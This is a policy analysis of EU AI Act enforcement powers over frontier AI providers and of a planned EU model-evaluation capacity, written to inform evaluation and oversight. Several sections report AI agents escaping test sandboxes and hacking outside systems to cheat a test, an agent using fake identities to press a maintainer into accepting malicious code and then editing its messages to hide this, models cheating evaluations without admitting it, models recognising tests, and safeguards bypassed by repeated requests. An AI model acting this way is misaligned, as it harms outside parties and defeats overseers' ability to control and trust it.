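Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves, with two exceptions. A provider can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through this process. It can also skip the test if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception was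 reasonable in 2025, when there were few good evaluators, but a provider could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

Under Measure 7.4, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing it. The report includes any available reports by external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The signatory also explains why it chose those evaluators or, if there were none, which exception it relied on. The Office can therefore read outside findings without running its own tests, but the signatory chose the evaluators and usually decided how much access to give them.

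The Code also covers testing after release. Under Measure 3.5, as summarised by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including those with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith, and not to train on the evaluators' prompts without consent. They can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. Again, a provider is excused if equally safe models are already available for testing.

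### The powers that began on 2 August

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies or from testers they selected, but the Commission has powers to check it itself. The table summarises the official texts on the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* pages.

| Power | When the Commission may use it | What it can require or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | To assess whether a provider complies with the Act, or when the Scientific Panel shows that it needs the information for its work | The documents a provider has to keep under the Act, and any other necessary information |
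| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risk at EU level | Access to the model through APIs or other technical means, including source code |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate", with an extra condition for orders to reduce risk | Compliance with certain duties, steps to reduce a risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
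| Fine (Article 101) | When a provider has intentionally or negligently broken the Act, or failed to comply with a request under the other three powers | Up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. Before sending one, the AI Office can invite the company to a "structured dialogue", where the two can settle what the Office needs. The company remains responsible if its lawyers send a misleading answer.

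Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. If it only wants to check whether a provider complies, it must also have found the available information insufficient, so in practice it has to ask questions first. This second condition does not apply when the Office investigates a systemic risk. Such an investigation typically follows an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office, but the Office can start one without an alert.

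Suppose a provider's agent escapes from a test network. The AI Office asks how the provider isolated the network, and the reply describes the barriers but not how the agent got past them. After consulting the Board, the Commission orders the provider to supply the same model with its filters off. The Commission's testers rebuild the network and the model escapes again, so the Commission has grounds to order better containment. The provider may instead offer to run such tests only on machines with no internet connection. The Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case.

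### How far an inspection can go

Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but leaves the details to a second law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the regulation allows the Commission to ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can access, which is enough for even the highest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. The provider must not impose limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can specify the required connection speed. A provider therefore could not justify a slow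 test by citing its rate limits for ordinary customers.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the inspectors' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A provider that could read the test prompts might train its model to pass the tests, or work out what the Commission suspected. But the provider would also need those logs to notice that somebody had stolen an inspector's account. If the Commission has them switched off, it should keep its own logs and watch them as carefully as the provider would have.

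The inspectors can be outside experts, and the Commission has to consider their recent contracts with providers when it judges their independence. Providers can object to an expert and give their reasons.

American export law could still prevent the Commission from inspecting a model. If the US Commerce Department again required a licence for foreign access, as it did in June, an American company could face a European fine for refusing access and American penalties for granting it. The Commission could decide not to fine the company, but it still would not have access to the model.

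### Orders and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can make a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine a provider for breaching Article 55, or restrict or withdraw a model, without such an evaluation. But to order something in between, such as the repair of a particular safeguard, it has to be able to test the model. Without good testers, it would have to choose between a fine, which would not itself fix the safeguard, and a market restriction, which may be far more than the problem requires.

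The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the provider appears to have broken the Act.

A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The company can see the documents behind the findings with other firms' secrets removed, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full versions. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court.

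Article 101 sets a single ceiling of 3% of turnover for every kind of breach, not the 1% that Christoph gives for refusing information or access. A single ceiling is sensible because a lower maximum for obstruction would make it cheaper to hide evidence of a serious failure than to admit it. The ceiling is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind the current size of fast-growing companies.

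### Supervision, not use

The Commission's powers do not give European ministries a model to work with. Virkkunen said in June that "access to models will become mandatory" where necessary once the powers began, according to Agence Europe, but she was referring to access for the AI Office. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, and Article 92 allows only checking compliance and investigating systemic risk, which do not include finding flaws in a tax authority's software.

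The Act also excludes AI systems that companies supply for military, defence or national security purposes, as Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* explains. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on which company supplies it, so the Act still covers the public version of Claude even though Anthropic supplies another version to the Pentagon. If European governments got isolated clusters for national security, as Grimm proposes, the AI Office would probably have no authority over the systems running there, and each government would have to do its own testing.

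### The dispute over models still in the laboratory

In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then hacked into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had got into three outside organisations during its own testing. Whether the Commission can punish either company depends partly on an exemption for research.

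Lawyers who think the incidents fall outside the Act can rely on the clear text of Article 2(8). As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces it, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Recital 25, in the version hosted by the Future of Life Institute, explains that this exemption is meant to support innovation and respect scientific freedom, and expressly includes research aimed at a product. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

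There is also a practical argument for a wide exemption. Developers find dangerous abilities by testing for them, and a company that risked a fine whenever a test went wrong might run fewer tests, or make them easier. A narrow exemption could also make companies less willing to disclose accidents.

The opposing side starts from Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale. The Code, as quoted by Pistillo (2025) in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, has signatories manage risk along the "entire model lifecycle", including before release. On this view, the Commission would be checking whether a company that sells a powerful model in Europe had properly assessed the danger of developing it, rather than regulating an experiment. Similarly, people familiar with the planned investigations said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during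 internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The lawyers can answer that Article 55 cannot impose duties on an activity that Article 2 excludes from the Act. They can also read "development" more narrowly, as covering faults that arise in training and harm people once the model is on sale.

It therefore matters when each model went on the market. Article 2(8) exempts testing before that date, so a company would find it much harder to rely on the exemption if it was testing a model it already sold in Europe. The same paragraph does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, but by this the Act means planned trials outside a laboratory. Nobody planned for these models to attack Hugging Face or anyone else, so this exclusion is of limited help to the Commission.

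A related dispute concerns models that a company's staff use for their own work. Pistillo, who works for the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that the Act generally covers such internal use unless the company built the model solely for scientific research. Staff can have a model long before its release; OpenAI's had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports part of his argument, since it exempts some models that companies use purely internally, but never a model with systemic risk. However, for a system that a company keeps for itself, "putting into service" means use in the EU, and most of the staff with early access to frontier models work in the United States. Pistillo accepts that the question is open. He also places research and testing before internal use outside the Act, so his reading would not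 settle the case of a model that escaped during a test.

The Commission seems to have the better argument if the model was on sale in Europe by the time of the test, and a reasonable one if the company released it there soon afterwards. Its case is weak for a prototype that never reaches the European market. This gap is serious because the models behind December's discoveries about cryptography were also unreleased. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter, and it will not do so until a company challenges a decision.

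### Four months of enforcement

According to Stan, the unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 people when the powers took effect. That is a small staff for work that ranges from reading safety reports to attacking frontier models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The first requests for information became public in early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

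On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission's questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later in Dublin, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

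The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of an inquiry into the summer's break-ins. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. This was an early sign that the Office would not accept whatever a company chose to send.

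In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If a company can no longer follow its model's reasoning, documents about that reasoning will not help a regulator much, which strengthens the case for testing the model directly.

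Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc, these could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc also quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, then, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings and had not yet used its power to inspect either company's models.

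The Commission can inspect a model without first opening proceedings, and opening them would not mean that it had found a breach. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. At the same pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would be unlikely to face fines before 2028, although they might change their testing much sooner to avoid one.

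### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, as Martino Lena (2026) mentions in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. A resident team could learn of an escape on the day it happened, whereas in the summer's incidents the AI Office had to wait for the companies to disclose the escapes and then ask for documents.

Anthropic's conduct in the autumn is an argument for the proposal. The company did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, which shows that a company can leave out even an experienced government tester when access is voluntary. A few days later, it committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, which suggests that resident evaluators are workable.

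The legal objections are considerable. A permanent presence would go well beyond Article 92, which provides for access to a particular model for a stated purpose. Much of what the team saw would be early research, which may be exempt. The main laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials have no power to enter a building without permission. Another American export restriction could also bar them as foreign nationals.

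A team of a few dozen is also too small to put useful groups of inspectors into several companies and still do its other work. Inspectors who spend years in one laboratory may come to share its staff's view of which risks are acceptable, though regular rotation would help. A provider under investigation could offer to host inspectors as a commitment under Article 93, which the Commission could then make binding. This would not require a new law, and it seems more likely than a general right to station inspectors in companies.

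Martino Lena argues that access would not be enough in any case, because providers make judgements that look like technical facts. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming that the model was able but unwilling. This avoids underestimating the model but sometimes overestimates it. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that providers have to declare and explain them. The list would make test results from different companies easier to compare, but it would not show whether a company had described its choices truthfully.

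### Checking what providers claim

Three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this concern in an open letter to EU leaders in November. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among those who joined them. According to Uuk, the signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

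An evaluation result is easier to check than the amount of computing power used to train a model. An inspector can repeat the test with the same version of the model, the same tools and the same budget, and the implementing regulation allows enough access for that. Training is over by the time anyone asks about computing power, so the inspector would need records from data centres, many of them outside Europe, and would have to make sure that the provider had not left some out. The provider could fairly object that handing over such records exposes commercial secrets, although the Act's confidentiality rules cover them.

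The letter also calls on the Commission to follow up its requests with all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Evaluations are a reasonable next step if the companies' answers are incomplete. The case for fines or removal was not yet established in November. The signatories wrote that AI systems had attacked European computer systems, but the Commission was still asking the companies where in the EU the incidents had done damage.

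Removing a model from the market would also take it away from European defenders, while attackers outside the EU would keep their access. Ordering a company to change how it contains its tests would address the summer's failures more directly and let defenders keep using the model. Under Article 93, however, the Commission can issue such an order only after an evaluation that substantiates its concerns.

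## Planned for 2027: the tests a European evaluation capacity would run

The European Commission needs skilled testers to make full use of its powers over AI companies. In section 2.2 of the Action Plan, it promises to launch a call in 2027 for an EU evaluation capacity for AI models. The capacity may cover several kinds of risk but must cover cybersecurity.

### What the capacity is for

The evaluation capacity would mainly run independent tests of what models can do and how well providers' safeguards work. Providers could use the results to manage their own risks and to help show that they comply with the AI Act and the Code of Practice. The AI Office would see the results too, because signatories of the Code have to pass on outside evaluators' reports. The Commission also wants early warnings when the evaluators identify a risk in biotechnology or cybersecurity.

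The capacity would not license models. A good result would not give a provider permission to sell its model, and a bad result would not stop the sale unless the Commission then used its own powers. The Commission writes in the plan's introduction that the EU will strengthen its ability to evaluate frontier AI "before it is released". But it states in a footnote that the capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body", the AI Act's term for an organisation that checks whether certain high-risk AI systems meet the law's requirements.

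Another footnote distinguishes the capacity from the planned testing platform. A power company might use the platform to test how well GPT-6 Astra finds flaws in a simulated substation. The capacity would test whether Astra could help a criminal shut the substation down, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would prevent that.

The Commission has not described the tests. The best public guide is the work of the UK's AISI, which tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published the design, results and main limits.

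### The attacker, the tasks and the network

An evaluator begins with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they already have and what they want. In its network tests, AISI assumed an attacker who already had a foothold in a company's network and told the model to take over the rest. A European evaluator worried about ransomware in hospitals might choose the same starting point, because criminals can often buy stolen passwords. An evaluator worried about a hostile state would also have to assume that the attacker has much more money and patience.

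AISI used two kinds of task. The first is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can check the answer, so nobody has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. AISI has 96 such tasks at four levels. The easiest suit someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest suit a specialist with more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert level. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

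Each challenge tests a narrow skill, but a real attack combines dozens of steps on many machines. AISI therefore also used The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range on which it later compared GLM-5.2 with closed models. The range simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, and the model has to survey the network and then take control of all of it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for 96 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

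The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes technology that controls industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI could not tell how well it would have attacked the industrial part. A European evaluator concerned with power stations could avoid this problem by starting some runs beyond the office network.

Both ranges were easier than a well-run company's network. They had no defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) also found undefended networks too easy, with an attacking agent taking over both of the study's networks when nothing opposed it.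 The European capacity should run each network test twice, once without defenders and once with people or software trying to throw the model out. The first result could be compared with AISI's, and the second would better show what the model could do against a bank's network.

### Elicitation and the computing budget

To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator has to give it suitable tools and enough computing power. Evaluators usually measure computing power in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. Everything the model reads or writes during a run counts towards the token limit. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at the harder challenges and 100 million for each attempt at a range.

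McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied how much token limits matter in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using up to 12 models and seven sets of tasks. They gave the models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. When a run became too long for the model to process at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. In the cyber tasks, the model also learned whether it had succeeded, but received no hints about partial progress. These methods were deliberately simple, and a determined attacker could probably do better.

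Low token limits hid a good deal of ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its cyber challenges only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. An evaluator cannot make up for a low limit by running the test more often. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts at 100 million tokens each. A hundred attempts at 10 million tokens each would use the same total, but on AISI's evidence all of them would fail.

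The number of tokens an agent needs grows with the length of the task. AISI compared 78 of its cyber challenges with 211 software tasks from METR. Agents needed thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones. A public body that kept the same token limit every year, perhaps to make its results comparable, would therefore underestimate the newest models most.

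Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so its average of 22 steps is a minimum. The European capacity should test models at several token budgets and publish the results for all of them. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the capacity should not report that it has found the model's limit.

### How many runs are enough

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next because its output is partly random. If its success rate is 10%, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). At the prices AISI quoted in July, a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85. An attacker with $850 could therefore make ten attempts and probably succeed at a task the model usually fails, provided that the failed attempts did not alert anyone.

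The same arithmetic limits what an evaluator can conclude from failure. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Evaluators call this 26% the upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence | Cost at $85 per attempt |
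|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $850 |
| 29 | 10% | about $2,500 |
| 100 | 3% | $8,500 |
| 299 | 1% | about $25,400 |

These sums are small for a public body, at least for a single range, but they would grow quickly with longer tasks. A run of a billion tokens would cost $850 at the same price. AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps limit this expense. According to AISI, it continues testing where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

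Small numbers of runs also make models hard to compare. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The last column of the table below gives the true success rates compatible with each result, calculated by the standard exact method.

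| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | True rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The intervals overlap widely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of about 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version was probably better, but the stronger evidence is that it completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

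All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may not be. If the evaluator has set the task up wrongly, a hundred failures are no more informative than one. An earlier attempt can also make a later one easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that a model saved time and money by building on access a different model had already gained. The European capacity should restore the whole network to its original state before each attempt and check that at least one person can solve the task as intended.

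### Comparing the model with people

A success rate means little to a minister or hospital director who does not know how hard the tasks are. Evaluators therefore measure how long the tasks take skilled people. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of its challenges and uses experts' estimates for the rest. From these times it calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

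In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably outperformed that trend. Other researchers have reached similar figures. METR's results imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks, and Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts, found 5.7 months for cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

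The trend is better established than any single model's score, because AISI has only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated time horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14, and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. Two institutes with different limits could therefore disagree about how fast AI is improving even if they tested the same models on the same tasks. The European capacity should include AISI's limits among its own, so that at least one set of its results is comparable with AISI's.

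### Testing the safeguards

AISI measures a model's ability with the provider's filters switched off. To judge the danger from the product people can use, an evaluator has to switch the filters back on and try to defeat them.

The simplest way to attack a safeguard is to repeat the request. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's challenges, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering compiled programs, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A provider might notice the repeated attempts and close the account, so the evaluator should test the monitoring as well as the filter, and record how many attempts an attacker can make before anyone reacts.

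The evaluator should also look for a method that defeats the filter on nearly every request, which is much more dangerous than a single wording that happens to get through. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces such methods even against the best-defended systems. The European capacity would need people who can develop attacks of this kind, because testing known attacks only shows whether the provider has defended against those attacks.

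Some models have safeguards so weak that there is little to test. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that a joint assessment by the British and American institutes in July found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from carrying out offensive cyber operations. Anyone who has an open-weight model's weights can remove its safeguards anyway, so evaluators can spend most of their time testing the model's abilities.

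### Reaching a judgement

The test results do not determine what a company or regulator should do. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones equally often, but OpenAI released its model to the public with safeguards, while Anthropic limited its own to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics cite these similar results as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Anthropic could answer that a release decision should also depend on whether the company's filters are good enough, and that in April it did not think its own were.

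Results also depend on which test the evaluator chooses. Kimi K3 completed the cyber range The Last Ones once in ten attempts, close enough to GPT-5.5's result that the difference could be due to chance. But on 41 other tasks in the same joint assessment, Kimi K3 produced no full exploits, while the leading American models produced them on 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An evaluator who used only the cyber range might have called the models similar. The European capacity needs several kinds of test, and it should explain any differences between their results rather than just average them.

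The evaluation capacity's report on a model would have to include the exact version, the tools, the filters, the token limits, the number of attempts and the feedback the model received. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish such choices and compare generations of models only at matching budgets. The report should also list what the evaluators could not test, as AISI did with defended networks. The exploits and the methods that defeated the safeguards belong in a confidential annex for the provider and the AI Office.

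A provider's own results are harder to check if nobody else can reproduce the test conditions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, examined the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the two models. It found that some of the headline results depend on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that are not available through the public API, and that this is common among the big companies. The European capacity could exactly repeat the tests behind a few of a provider's most important claims if the provider gave it the same settings.

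### Models that recognise or cheat a test

Apollo Research and Anthropic had found that models sometimes behave differently when they suspect they are being evaluated. An AISI experiment in April 2026 showed how much a model can learn about who is testing it. The institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

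A model that recognises a test may hold back, so the evaluator underestimates its capabilities. It may also take risks it would avoid elsewhere because it thinks nothing is real, and so look worse behaved than it would be in use. Before each evaluation, the capacity should have an agent search the test environment for names, dates and accounts that could reveal the test, and then remove them. The agent will not find everything, so the capacity should also read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, report how often they occur, and ask for access to the model's internals when a release depends on the model failing a test.

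Cheating causes the opposite problem, because it can make a model appear to have a skill it lacks. AISI says a model cheats when it goes outside the scope of a task or breaks its rules to reach the goal, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that marks the test. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

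AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning either. AISI uses another model to scan the records and has people review them before it publishes a result. It believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, but it cannot be certain.

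A suite of 71 challenges with five attempts each produces 355 records, and at AISI's rates between 28 and 50 of them would contain an attempt to cheat. Reviewers need time to find those records and decide whether each attempt affected the score. This problem badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The European capacity should therefore plan its reviewing time before it decides how many runs to order.

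### Outgrown tests and short deadlines

Evaluators learn very little from a test that every good model passes, a problem they call saturation. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest challenges on every attempt, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. The challenges still help measure weaker models, but evaluators can't use them to tell which of these two models is better or how much better the next one is. RAND's researchers also think capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation.

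The capacity will always have to keep building harder tests. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow almost sixfold in a year. The Last Ones, a network that takes an expert 20 hours, would then need a successor that takes nearly 120 hours to be equally demanding a year later. Because each expert attempt would take about three working weeks, the capacity will probably have to accept experts' estimates of how long most of its longest tasks take. It should keep those tasks private so that no model trains on the solutions.

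The evaluation capacity should also keep some old tests. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. If a provider skips outside testing because a similar model has already passed, it may therefore miss a particular skill at which the new model is worse, even if the new model does as well on average.

Evaluators often have to do all this in a few days. They can run a hundred attempts at the same time, but a small team still needs time to read the long records these produce. AISI warns that time pressure may prevent outside evaluators from checking their results well enough to be highly confident in them. The capacity should have its networks, budgets and review procedures ready before a model arrives, and should agree with the provider on what it will leave out if it gets one week instead of four.

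An early deadline also means that evaluators test an early version of the model. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed Cooling Tower, even though Anthropic had not announced a new model between them. An evaluator who tests a version from three weeks before release should repeat at least the most important tests on the final one.

### Keeping a test away from real systems

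On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, were therefore affected.

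In the worst case, the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. One agent also left public instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Those runs were not independent, so the one-in-five figure is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

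The agents had not escaped from the sandbox. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it, and had switched off the providers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its limits. This mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, since other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

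AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Its general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic, and it had no system for monitoring the evaluation itself. The institute has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each test, and it is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test.

The European capacity should adopt these rules from the start. Most tests need no live internet, because evaluators can copy the necessary software and web pages into the simulated network in advance. If a test does need it, the capacity could allow connections only to a short list of addresses and keep someone on duty who can stop the run. These limits make the test somewhat less realistic, and a model that would have downloaded an unusual tool may score lower. This is acceptable, and the report can mention it.

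eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring after AISI's incident. If a new European body lacked a secure test environment, providers might refuse to give it their most capable models with the filters off. It would also have little credibility as an evaluator of OpenAI and Anthropic, which the AI Office has been questioning about their own tests that reached real systems.

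### Biology and loss of control

The European Commission names biology as another field in which general-purpose models are becoming more capable and could endanger public health. Because evaluators cannot let a model carry out a biological attack, they have to use harmless substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods or supervised experiments with safe organisms, and then judge how far the results apply to a real attack. Extra computing power may also help less in biology. AISI found that it helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running a program, and that on a set of medical questions every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget.

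Biological evaluators also have to consider specialised models. In October 2026 AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. Removing it worked well as a safeguard and didn't damage other abilities, but further training could undo the effect. A European evaluator would therefore have to fine-tune such a model before calling it safe. AISI also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool offers less protection than its developer may think.

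*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Evaluators have to test both whether a model can escape human control and whether it tends to act against instructions. AISI has tests for whether a model can break out of a sandbox or copy itself to other machines. To see how models tend to act, it observes them in simulations. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model.

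Behaviour that common is easy to detect. A model that did something similar in one run out of a thousand would have about a 90% chance of completing a 100-run test without an incident, and companies run their agents far more than 100 times.

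## Planned for 2027: who would staff, fund and supervise the evaluation capacity

The European Commission wants a European body to start evaluating advanced AI models in 2027, but it has said little about who would employ the staff or pay for the computers. An evaluator needs about 3,000 runs, and people to read the records, for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs.

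### The promised call

The European Commission promises in the Action Plan "a dedicated call for the establishment of an EU evaluation capacity". A call invites organisations to apply for EU money or a contract, so the Commission apparently does not plan to do the work with its own staff. It said in the press release that it expected the capacity to be operational in 2027.

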